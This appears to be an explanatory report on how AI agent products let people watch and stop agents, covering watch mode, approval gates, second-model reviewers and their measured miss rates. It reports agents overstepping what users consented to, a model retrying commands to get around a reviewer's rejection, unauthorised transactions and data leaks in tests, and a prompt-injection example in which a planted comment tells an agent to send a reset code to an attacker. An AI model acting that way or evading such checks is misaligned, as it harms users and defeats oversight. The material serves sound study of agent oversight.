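# Real-time monitoring modes for AI agents: what users see and what outsiders can verify

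## AI agents, their runs, and who can see them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or a company's business software. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can buy a product, edit a file or send an email. Some agent products include a real-time monitoring mode, which shows a person the agent's steps as they happen and lets that person intervene. A company can easily announce such a mode, but it is much harder for outsiders to find out whether it was running during a particular purchase, partly because of how agents work and who holds the record of what they did.

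### One run, step by step

A run is one execution of a task, from the instruction or trigger to the end. For example, a run starts when a user asks ChatGPT to find running shoes in size 42 for under $120 and order them. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, the shopping takes place in a browser on a remote computer, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

The language model inside the agent only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to act, such as by opening an address, clicking or typing. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model produces its next request. One turn of this loop is a step. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the January 2025 announcement of an earlier agent, describes a simple version in which the model receives screenshots of the browser and replies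 with mouse and keyboard actions. Between tool calls, the model may also write out its reasoning ("the first pair is out of stock in 42, so try the second"), often called its chain of thought. The execution trace is the stored record of the steps, the tool calls and, in some products, the written reasoning.

The shoe run might go as follows. By default, the agent asks permission before it opens a new website. It then searches, compares shoes and puts a pair in the basket. If the shop requires a login, the agent pauses while the user fills in a secure form, which sends the password to the remote browser but not to the model. The agent pauses again at checkout, because OpenAI designs the product to request confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user financially. The payment is a critical step, an action where a mistake would cause serious harm or be hard to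 undo, and the pause before it is an approval gate. Once the user confirms, the order goes through and the run ends.

Between those pauses, nobody has to be present, and the run continues even after the user closes the computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, a schedule or an event such as a new email can also start a task without the user.

### What each party can see

The user sees what the product displays, which in the shoe run is progress in the conversation, a preview of the login form, the confirmation requests and the result. A user who leaves after typing the request sees the pauses, the outcome and any record the product keeps.

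The platform, meaning the company whose product people use to build and run agents, usually holds far more. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since replaced with ChatGPT Work, the company kept the chats, the agent's browsing history and its screenshots until the user deleted them, and then removed them from its systems within 90 days. The product took no screenshots while the user was controlling the browser, which protected passwords but also meant that there were no screenshots of the checkout if the user took over to finish it.

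OpenAI is both the model developer and the platform here. When these are different companies, the developer sees less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers both situations. In Claude Code, its own coding agent, Anthropic could follow a session from start to finish. For agents that customers had built on its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, it could not reliably join separate requests into sessions, so it analysed tool calls one at a time. From a sample of 998,481 such calls, it estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. But Claude made those classifications from the context around each call, and Anthropic could not observe any later human review or tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real.

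A deployer is a business that configures an agent on a platform and uses it, such as a running club that sets one up to reorder shoes for its members. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assumed that deployers see an agent's inputs and outputs by default because they run the agent. But they defined a deployer as any company that serves agents, or the models inside them, to users, which includes the platform. A business customer can see much less. Employers using ChatGPT agent received compliance logs that included the conversations but not the individual actions, the app requests or the chain of thought. The club's manager could have seen that someone asked for shoes, but not which pages the agent clicked through to get them. The deployer does have some control. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that write data require human approval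 by default, and that an agent's author can configure this.

An agent also deals with other people and businesses, in this case the shop, which sometimes receives little more than an order. With ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that OpenAI introduced in November 2026, the user reviews the items and the total, and the shop receives an address, contact details and a payment token in place of the card number (Financial Express, *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*). A shop may not know that its customer is an agent. Modern Retail's *2026 will prove whether AI checkout is here to stay* (2026) reports that when someone bought through Perplexity, the merchant saw a charge from a Perplexity employee. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that only 7 of 30 agents published stable identifiers and network addresses by which a website could recognise them,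 while 6 used identifiers resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that signed its web requests cryptographically. A shop can use such a signature to learn where a request came from, but not whether anyone was monitoring the agent.

An outside auditor, who takes no part in the run, can read what the company publishes, open an account and start their own runs, or ask the company for traces. Only the requested traces can show the auditor other people's runs, and the company decides what to hand over.

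Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that developers can make agents log their activities automatically and in detail, which makes them in some ways more legible than human agents, but finds that visibility into them remains limited. For outsiders, the problem is largely a lack of access to records rather than a lack of records.

### Three kinds of watching

"Monitoring" can refer to quite different activities, and all of them can occur in the shoe run.

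A real-time monitoring mode lets the user watch the screen, and the user is best placed to notice that the agent has chosen the wrong size.

An automated monitor is software, often another model, that examines the steps of an agent's run and can flag or block them. In OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, a second model checks login requests for signs of phishing before the user sees them. Chan and colleagues use "real-time monitoring" to mean this kind of analysis, done by or for the companies that serve the agent or its tools, so their term does not imply that a user is watching.

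The provider can also look for abuse. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI allowed a limited number of authorised staff and contractors to view user content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse or security incidents. It also allowed access for other purposes, including support, legal matters and, unless the user had opted out, improving its models. A provider looking for fraud or an attack has no particular reason to notice an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong shoe size.

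A company can therefore say truthfully that it monitors its agents when no user has watched a single step.

### Levels of autonomy and types of product

How much a user could watch, and do about it, depends on the role that the product leaves for them. Engineers have graded automation in this way for decades; an early ten-level scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, dealt with the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and distinguish five levels by the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a research assignment. Applied to the shoes, they look like this:

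- **Level 1, operator.** The user does the shopping and calls on the agent for help, for instance to summarise the reviews on a page.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** User and agent plan and act together. The user can edit the plan or take over the agent's work at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks for preferences, such as cushioning or low weight. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take control.
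- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it cannot go on alone: it has hit a failure, lacks a password or needs a signature on a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent buys the shoes. The user can read activity logs, and the only control is an emergency off-switch.

The scale has caught on somewhat. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts it unchanged.

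Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from capability, so the same model could power all five versions of the shoe run. Their "user" can also be another AI system, so an approver in their sense doesn't have to be a person. Real products can span several levels. Feng and colleagues put Operator at Level 2, Staufer and colleagues rate its successor, ChatGPT Agent, at Levels 2 to 4, and today's cloud browser combines Level 4 approvals with a Level 2 option to take over.

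A level also describes an agent's design rather than a particular run. Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party could test an agent and certify the highest level at which it operates, with renewal whenever its tools or environment change. Such a certificate might establish that an agent stops for approval before paying, but not whether the user read a particular request before tapping "confirm". The paper lists this kind of rubber-stamping among the open problems of Level 4.

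Staufer and colleagues sort agents into three types of product, which tend to sit at different levels.

| Type | Agents in the Index | Examples | Typical autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Manus | Levels 1–3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon | Levels 4–5 |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, HubSpot Breeze | Levels 1–2 during design, 3–5 once deployed |

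The enterprise row has two entries because a person first builds the agent by hand, and then events such as a changed database record may trigger it with no person involved. The types are not strictly separated. For example, the paper treats a product called Browser Use as a browser agent when it discusses autonomy, but the AI Agent Index website lists it under enterprise.

### The AI Agent Index and its limits

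The Index, published in February 2026, is the main survey of what agent products offer and what their makers disclose. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that were publicly available, general-purpose, usable without programming skill and prominent by at least one measure, such as search traffic or the developer's market value. It records 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, including approval requirements, the monitoring of runs and the means of stopping the agent. Seven authors filled in the fields, and at least one other person reviewed each entry.

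They used only public documentation, websites, demos, papers and governance documents. Where they could, they opened accounts and looked at the interfaces, but they ran no experiments. An entry on monitoring therefore records what a company says or displays, and nobody checked that the feature works as described. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, the entry covers the most capable agent a customer could readily configure, which may differ a good deal from the agents customers run.

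The AI Agent Index uses "None found" when its researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something is absent. For example, the web-conduct field in its *ChatGPT Agent* entry reads "None found specific to ChatGPT Agent, likely similar to ChatGPT", where the second half is a guess about the product. A company with "None found" in its monitoring field may monitor every run but never have written about it. The researchers could find no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields.

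The companies received the draft entries and had four weeks to correct them and fill these gaps. By publication, 23% had responded in some form, but companies had commented substantively on only 4 of the 30 agents.

The Index is also a snapshot of 31 December 2025, and it is already out of date in places. ChatGPT Agent, one of its three case studies, is no longer available. In July 2026, OpenAI said it would also phase out the standalone Atlas browser, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. The Index's counts are still the best available evidence of industry habits, but they are a poor guide to what any one product does now.

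### Five claims about monitoring

A company's claim that people can monitor its agent can be understood in five ways. Each interpretation requires different evidence, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the next.

1. **Monitoring is offered.** The product has the feature. Documentation can show this, and it is nearly all that the Index can speak to, including its count of five agents with a "watch mode" for critical steps.
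2. **It is switched on.** The feature is active for this user, this agent and this website. Defaults help to settle the question only if neither the user nor the deployer has changed them.
3. **It ran in this run.** During the shoe purchase itself the monitoring software was working and received the agent's steps. A setting shows what should have happened. For what did happen, someone needs a record of that run and a reason to trust it.
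4. **Someone watched.** A person was looking at the steps as they appeared. The display can work perfectly while the user is in the kitchen.
5. **It would have caught a problem.** Had the agent put two pairs in the basket, or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a product review, the person or the automated monitor would have noticed in time to stop the payment. A user can stare at the screen throughout and still miss the second pair.

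## What a real-time monitoring mode is

Even the claim that a product offers monitoring is hard to judge without a precise definition. A feature is a real-time monitoring mode if it meets four conditions:

1. **The display is live.** The person sees each step as it happens, or soon enough afterwards to affect the next one.
2. **It covers the individual run.** The person sees the steps of this purchase and not just totals for all purchases.
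3. **The person can intervene.** They can pause, stop or redirect the agent, or take over from it.
4. **It is active at the critical steps.** The display and the controls still work when the agent pays for, sends or deletes something.

Each condition matters in the shoe run. A display that lags by ten minutes shows an order that has already gone through. A count of the day's orders doesn't show the shoe size. Without a stop button, the user can only watch the mistake happen. A display that goes blank at checkout hides the only step that costs money.

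Many features that sound like monitoring meet only some of the conditions:

| Feature | Live? | Covers the run? | Can a person intervene? | Active at critical steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live view | Yes | Yes | Only with a stop or takeover control | Yes, if it stays on throughout |
| Approval gate | At one moment | Only the proposed action | Yes | Yes, wherever the agent stops |
| User takeover | Yes | Only the part the user does | Yes | Only if the user takes over there |
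| Stored trace | No | Yes | No | Too late to help |
| Session recording | No | Yes | No | Too late to help |
| Usage dashboard | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Automated monitor | Yes | Yes | Only if it alerts someone | If it checks those steps |
| Watch mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where the company treats the context as sensitive |

A session recording lets someone replay what the browser displayed. Like a stored trace, it comes too late for anyone to stop the agent. But if a product shows the trace line by line during the run, the trace works as a live text view.

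A usage dashboard is the furthest from monitoring a run. For workspace agents, which businesses build and share in ChatGPT, OpenAI reports how many runs an agent has completed and how many people use it. A manager couldn't tell from those figures that an agent had ordered the wrong shoes in one run.

An approval gate gives the user control over one action but shows little of how the agent reached it. Someone who confirms a $110 pair of shoes doesn't see the cheaper pair that the agent skipped. Users take over mostly to get the agent past obstacles. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer had to take over on Apple's affiliate dashboard to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. He got through after several attempts, and the agent resumed collecting his data.

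A live view with a stop button meets all four conditions even when nobody is present. Watch mode was OpenAI's attempt to make sure that someone was.

### How watch mode worked

OpenAI introduced watch mode with Operator in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the agent, it worked like this:

1. The agent opens a website where a mistake could do more damage than usual. OpenAI's example is an email service, where Operator might accidentally share sensitive information.
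2. The agent reads, clicks and types as normal while the user stays on the page and remains active.
3. If the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, the product pauses the run and shows a warning.
4. When the user comes back, they can resume the run.

Watch mode works much like the dead man's switch on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The user's behaviour triggers the pause, whereas an approval gate responds to what the agent is about to do. Watch mode could therefore stop an agent that was harmlessly scrolling through an inbox, or let one delete the wrong messages as long as the user seemed to be there. OpenAI's description doesn't specify how long a user can sit still before the product counts them as inactive.

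The choice of email makes sense given OpenAI's own test results. The company ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and managing email, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially severe, and three of those happened in email. The agent sent one message to the wrong recipient and twice wrongly removed labels in bulk. The other two were a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food delivery. It is less clear that watch mode would have covered those two, since OpenAI applied it to "certain websites" and did not name calendars or food delivery among its examples.

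ChatGPT agent, which succeeded Operator in July 2025, kept watch mode on for longer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), once the agent entered a sensitive context in its visual browser, such as a signed-in email or bank account, the mode stayed on for the rest of the run. The run paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

A hypothetical example on OpenAI's help page for the product suggests why the longer duration matters. A user asks the agent to pick a restaurant after checking their calendar and recent emails. During its research, the agent comes across a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's website. A mode that switched off when the agent left Gmail would miss the agent sending the code.

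OpenAI's description of watch mode mentions only the visual browser, but ChatGPT agent could also run code in a terminal and reach data through connectors, which linked it directly to services such as Google Drive. An agent that read a mailbox through a connector might have handled the same private messages without triggering watch mode.

Atlas, the browser OpenAI released in October 2025, had a similar pause. Its agent worked in the user's browser, including on websites where the user was already signed in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent would pause on "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions" to make sure the user was watching. A user who didn't want the agent to have access to those accounts could run it in a logged-out mode. OpenAI's product documentation, *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, still included the pause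 in June 2026.

### The risks it was meant to reduce

OpenAI listed watch mode as a ChatGPT agent safeguard against prompt injections, mistakes by the agent (including failing to ask for confirmation when it should), and harmful user requests.

Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page, email or other content so that the agent will follow them. A user who is watching might notice the agent leave the restaurant listings and open a password email. OpenAI's best evidence for this comes from Operator, which it tested on 31 injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. The model was susceptible to 62% of them with no safeguards, and the final version to 23%. A manual review found only one truly concerning case among those that remained. An automated monitor caught it, and OpenAI added that watch mode covered it too. That is weak support for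 watch mode, because "covered" means only that the rule would have required a user to be there, not that a user in the test saw the attack and stopped it.

Watch mode can also prevent mistakes, because a user who is present can stop the agent before it sends the wrong email. It provides some backup for approval gates too. In OpenAI's tests, the model usually asked for confirmation when it should have, but not always. If the model doesn't ask, a user who is watching still has a chance to object. OpenAI gave no test results for watch mode itself, so it is unclear how much the mode helped.

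It is less obvious how supervision would prevent deliberate misuse, since the person supervising wants the harmful result. Supervision may only slow misuse down, because someone who has to be present for each run can't easily leave dozens going overnight.

### Five agents in thirty

Few companies besides OpenAI offered such a mode. The AI Agent Index found that 5 of 30 agents had a watch mode for critical steps at the end of 2025.

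The count doesn't correspond directly to the four conditions. In its entry for ChatGPT Agent, the AI Agent Index lists watch mode under usage monitoring and statistics, as a requirement for user oversight of sensitive tasks. It lists the visible reasoning and record of actions in another field, and the user's ability to pause or stop the agent in a third. So an agent might meet all four conditions, with a live display, a stop button and approval gates, without counting towards the five. The short description of watch mode also leaves out what happens when the user leaves, which determines whether watching is required or only suggested.

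At least one of the five watch modes has since disappeared, along with ChatGPT Agent.

### Live views that nobody has to watch

Other companies show the agent's work without requiring anyone to watch. Browser Run, a service from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, provides cloud browsers that developers can connect to their own agents. Features announced in Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* in 2026 let a developer watch any active session. The display shows the page along with its underlying structure, error messages and network requests, which is more detail than a typical consumer sees.

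The developer can also share this view. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes a process in which the developer's software retrieves a link to the session when it reaches, for example, a login page, and sends the link to a person through Slack or email. That person opens the link and logs in through the live browser, and the software detects the change and continues. Each link is valid for five minutes, after which the software has to request a new one.

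Browser Run can therefore meet all four conditions, but the developer decides whether it does. If a running club used it to reorder shoes, its members would see the live view only if the developer sent them the link or built it into the club's website. According to Cloudflare's announcement, a person also has to open the session on their own initiative, since a way for the agent to signal that it needs help is planned but not yet available.

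The developer also decides whether Browser Run records a session, by setting an option when launching the browser. The recording captures the page's structure as it changes, so someone can replay the session later. If the developer leaves the option off and nobody opens the live view, the run may finish unseen and leave no recording to check.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, takes a similar approach with its personal agent. According to xAI's *Work with Grok Bot*, users can open a preview of the agent's computer that shows its clicks, typing and navigation, and can leave the preview while the work continues. The agent may ask the user to take over for passwords, CAPTCHAs, payments and identity checks. It thus involves a person at some of the steps that worried OpenAI, but doesn't ask them to watch in between.

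### OpenAI's move to unattended runs

In July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and started to wind down its Atlas browser. The launch announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), describes an agent that can work on a project for hours and continue with scheduled tasks while the user is away from both computer and phone. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave Atlas users until 9 August to export their data before the browser stopped working.

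At first, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser did not encounter the situations OpenAI had built watch mode for. It worked only on public pages and could not sign in to websites or complete payments. OpenAI said the task stopped if a site required either step.

An update on 25 August, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), let people on the Plus and Pro plans sign in to some websites through the cloud browser, hand over a task and step away while the agent kept working. The session may stay signed in for later tasks. OpenAI suggests using the feature to compare plans in a utility account, for example, or to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software.

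Within about thirteen months, OpenAI went from requiring the user to be present on sensitive signed-in sites, to having the agent stop at the login page, to letting it continue alone after login.

Watch mode does not appear in the current documentation for ChatGPT Work. As of late November 2026, the cloud browser's help page lists three reasons for a task to pause: the agent needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. It does not list the user's absence. Continuing a task after the user closed the computer would have broken the old watch mode rule on any site it covered.

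The rule doesn't seem to have carried over to the desktop products either. In the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, the user can see the same page as the agent and easily follow along. But neither OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* nor its *Using your computer and browser*, which also covers desktop apps and Chrome, mentions a requirement that the user stay. The name "watch mode" still appears in the old help text for ChatGPT agent, below a notice that the product is no longer available.

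For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, staying present is now only a recommendation. OpenAI's *Computer Use* tells users to stay present when the agent deals with payments, passwords, or account and security settings. But the same page describes an optional feature that lets Codex operate a Mac after the screen has locked, with the displays covered. If it detects someone using the keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again and won't unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand. This protects the computer from passers-by, but it also means the agent loses access when someone shows up, which is the reverse of watch mode.

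Watch mode most likely ended with ChatGPT agent and Atlas. OpenAI had written in the ChatGPT agent card that it might revisit the mode as other safeguards improved and as it learned from deployment. An undocumented pause could still exist on a few websites, but users have no reason to rely on it.

Real-time monitoring is still available. According to Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You*, a user can watch the cloud browser live and ask for a link to take control of it. Together with the stop control and the confirmations before payments, these features meet the four conditions whenever a user chooses to look.

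OpenAI has also automated more of the monitoring. In ChatGPT Work, a feature called auto-review uses a model to check important actions involving connected tools before they happen, partly to prevent the agent from sharing sensitive information without permission. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for cases where an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions. If the software detects such a case, it can pause or stop the conversation and let the user decide what happens next. Watch mode paused the run when the user left, but this monitor calls the user back only when the agent seems to have made a mistake.

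OpenAI's newest agents, Dots, were introduced on 29 September 2026 and work around the clock on their own computers. NewsBricks' *OpenAI Introduces Dots That Keep Working After You Log Off* describes a live screen that the user can open at any time. Users can set rules for when a Dot should ask permission, and sensitive tasks such as changing passwords or permanently deleting data require explicit consent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. In December, OpenAI announced that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission they already had, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports.

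Payments still require a person to be present, if only briefly. When a Dot pays through ChatGPT Wallet, the user authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. The scan is better evidence that a person is present than an open browser tab, but it doesn't show that anyone saw the steps before the payment.

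### Should someone have to be there?

The best argument for required presence is that some harm happens before any approval gate. An agent can leak private data by typing it into a form or opening an address that contains it, and neither action has to look like a payment or a sent email. In OpenAI's tests of attacks that tried to make ChatGPT agent fetch and leak sensitive information through its visual browser, the model resisted 67%, compared with 75% for a version of Operator. These figures exclude the effect of monitors and other safeguards, but they show why a company might want a further safeguard that doesn't depend on the model to stop and ask.

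Requiring a user to be present would also help outsiders. If an agent can't continue on a banking site without an active user, a completed run there is some evidence that a user was present. It doesn't prove that the user paid attention, and it depends on evidence that the mode was on and working. Once agents can finish the same task alone, a completed run is evidence of a user's presence only at the points where someone had to approve an action.

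The first argument against this mode is that agents are meant to save time, and a user who has to watch one compare forty pairs of shoes saves little over doing it themselves. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that tasks in Atlas's agent mode tended to stop after a few minutes, which made it less useful for long or complex work. Whatever caused those stops, a rule that halts the agent whenever the user leaves would have much the same effect on a job that takes hours.

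Some tasks may run when nobody is there to watch, such as when a new email starts one at three in the morning. Businesses can also set up team tasks, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe as recurring work that several colleagues maintain and whose results they can review. If a team task required someone to be present, the company would first have to decide which colleague that should be.

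Supporters of unattended work can also argue that requiring users to be present is a poor use of their attention. A user who has to keep a window open for an hour may stop looking after five minutes, whereas a monitor can check every step and call the user only when something seems wrong. This argument depends on the quality of the monitor, because a user who returns only after an alert can help with the problems the monitor detected but has no chance to catch the ones it missed. The disagreement therefore depends on whether automated monitors and approval gates catch what a watching user would have caught. OpenAI's published tests of Operator and ChatGPT agent don't resolve this because they didn't measure what a watching user would catch.

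A company can also limit what an agent may do when it has no assigned task. A Dot without a task does background research through connected apps, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that it can only read then. It can't send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. This removes most of the critical steps from work that nobody asked for. The limit doesn't apply to the shoes, because the user asked for them, so the Dot can keep shopping with full access to its browser after the user has gone to bed.

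## Which steps count as critical

An agent can stop at critical steps only if something identifies them during the run, such as a list of websites, a list of action types, the agent's own judgement or a second model. Someone first has to decide what makes a step critical. For Operator, OpenAI based this decision on how much harm a task or action could do to the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result.

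### Severity and reversibility

OpenAI also uses shoe shopping as an example. Searching does no harm, but completing the purchase may leave the user with the wrong pair. OpenAI therefore required safeguards for purchases, as it did for sending emails and deleting calendar events. It considered some tasks, such as trading stocks, too risky even with the user's approval, and trained the agent to refuse them. But in a test by OpenAI, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the later version of Operator.

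Neither criterion is enough alone. Nobody can unsend an email with a typo in it, but the typo hardly matters. A bank may be able to recall a large transfer, but few people would want an agent to make one without asking.

Reversibility also depends on where the action takes place. A deleted file can be restored if the folder keeps old versions, but otherwise the loss is permanent. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore treats reversibility as something the deployment must guarantee by supplying backups and recovery commands. The paper sorts agents' actions into five classes, from R0 to R4, and its default gate requires approval from R2 upwards. It keeps severity as a separate check.

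An agent may fail to undo a step even when the step is reversible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes difficult tests in which a coding agent, after a long run, had to undo its own changes while leaving the user's work intact. GPT-5.5 reverted its changes perfectly 52% of the time, up from 18% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Rules by website and by type of action

Watch mode turned on largely according to which website the agent was using. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, has a similar rule. Anthropic says Claude needs approval for every action on some websites. Such a rule is simple, but it treats reading an inbox the same as emptying it, and it misses critical steps on any website that isn't on the list.

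ChatGPT Work separates access to a website from approval of what the agent does there. OpenAI offers three settings for access:

- **Always ask**, the default, lets the user review every request to open a new website.
- **Auto approve** has ChatGPT check the address and ask the user only if it seems unsafe.
- **Always allow** opens every website without asking. OpenAI advises against it.

Users can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting. These settings don't remove the separate confirmation before consequential actions, so someone who has allowed a shoe shop should still be asked to confirm at checkout. The MacStories reviewer described the same separation but didn't test it with a purchase.

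Connected apps have their own permission settings. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user can have the agent ask before everything, let it read freely, or let it also take actions that OpenAI's system classifies as low-risk. Some apps offer a fourth option that allows all supported actions. Since ChatGPT chooses between a connected app and the browser, the same email could come under different rules depending on which one it uses.

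OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that company administrators can also block websites for Codex, decide whether an approval lasts for one turn or a whole conversation, and turn off automatic review for particular sites.

The French company Mistral relies more on the type of action. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its agent, Work, asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes data in an external system. The user can approve the action once, decline it or allow that function for the rest of the session. Each function also has a longer-lasting setting that lets the agent use it without asking. Mistral suggests allowing functions that only read data and keeping approval for the rest until the user trusts them.

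This rule is easier to predict than OpenAI's, since nobody has to judge whether an action is consequential. But it interrupts the user more often, because saving a comment and deleting a customer both trigger an approval request. The rule is also much weaker once the user has pre-approved a function. Mistral writes that nothing important happens in a connected tool without the user's approval, but a user who has switched on "Always allow" for deletions gave that approval before knowing what the agent would delete.

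*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk to the whole request, including its details, rather than to the function's name alone. A narrow search and a bulk export can therefore receive different ratings even when they use the same tool, whereas a rule that lets the agent "read" would allow both.

### The agent's own judgement

Many of OpenAI's confirmations depend on the model recognising that it should ask. Operator's errors without safeguards show why confirmations are needed. It made five errors of the more serious kind in 100 prompts, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

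OpenAI then measured recall, the share of actions needing confirmation where the model asked for it. The original test had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test when moving Operator to its o3 model, and later system cards report similar tests.

| Model | Date | General | Payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
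| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

ChatGPT agent also asked every time before changing permissions, for example on a shared document. OpenAI called the agent's general figure of 91% an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. Small differences in the table mean little, because the ChatGPT agent card lists the two versions of Operator at 90.8% and 92.1%, lower than the figures in their own cards.

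These tests count a missed confirmation only where OpenAI's policy calls for one, so a model loses no points if it acts without confirmation in a case the policy omits. Recall also doesn't penalise needless questions, so an agent that asked for confirmation before every click would score 100%. The results may not hold for agents that other companies build with OpenAI's API, because OpenAI lets those developers customise the confirmation policy.

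OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures what the agent ended up doing. OpenAI placed models in realistic workplace software with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and ran them with and without the written policy on when to ask. The policy reduced harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the more careful Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data didn't improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). Even with the policy, Astra had a 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions, so a perfect score for payments on the earlier tests doesn't mean that a model will always ask under harder conditions.

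Other agents can fail to act on a visible danger. In *SEAM* (2026), computer-use agents confirmed a harmful booking in 39–63% of cases even when the relevant fact about a person was on the booking form.

### Review by a second model

A second model can check the agent's judgement before an action goes ahead. Operator had an early version of this check, which scanned the screen for prompt injections and paused the run when it flagged one. It detected 99% of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.

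Codex's auto-review covers more kinds of danger. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without approval. When it requests to act outside the sandbox, a second model approves or rejects the request based on the user's intent and the action's likely effects. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and went unreviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After four rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

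An approval rate of 99% doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the reviewer approved. To test this, Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted, such as by weakening security settings. The reviewer caught 90.3% of them. The reviewer also helps only if the agent accepts its decisions. In a later OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did.

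Anthropic built a similar check for Claude Code. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Real cases make a more realistic test than artificial ones, but the 17% represents only about nine misses.

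Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a later test that compared the check with people. Researchers slipped dangerous commands into approval requests, and the check blocked 89% of them, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. Many of the testers were probably approving out of habit, and they had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic made the check the default for many Claude Code users in August and began extending it to most Claude apps in late October. For these users, a model now makes many of the decisions about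 which steps need a person's approval.

### Ten stops in one run

A recall of 92% sounds high, but a long run may contain many steps that need a stop. If the agent catches each one independently with probability *p*, it catches all *n* of them with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten stops:

- At 92%, the chance is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%.
- At 99.9%, it is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%.

At the lower rate, more than half of such runs would include at least one missed stop. On the same assumption, a second reviewer that independently caught 90.3% of the steps the agent missed would raise the chance of catching all ten to about 93%.

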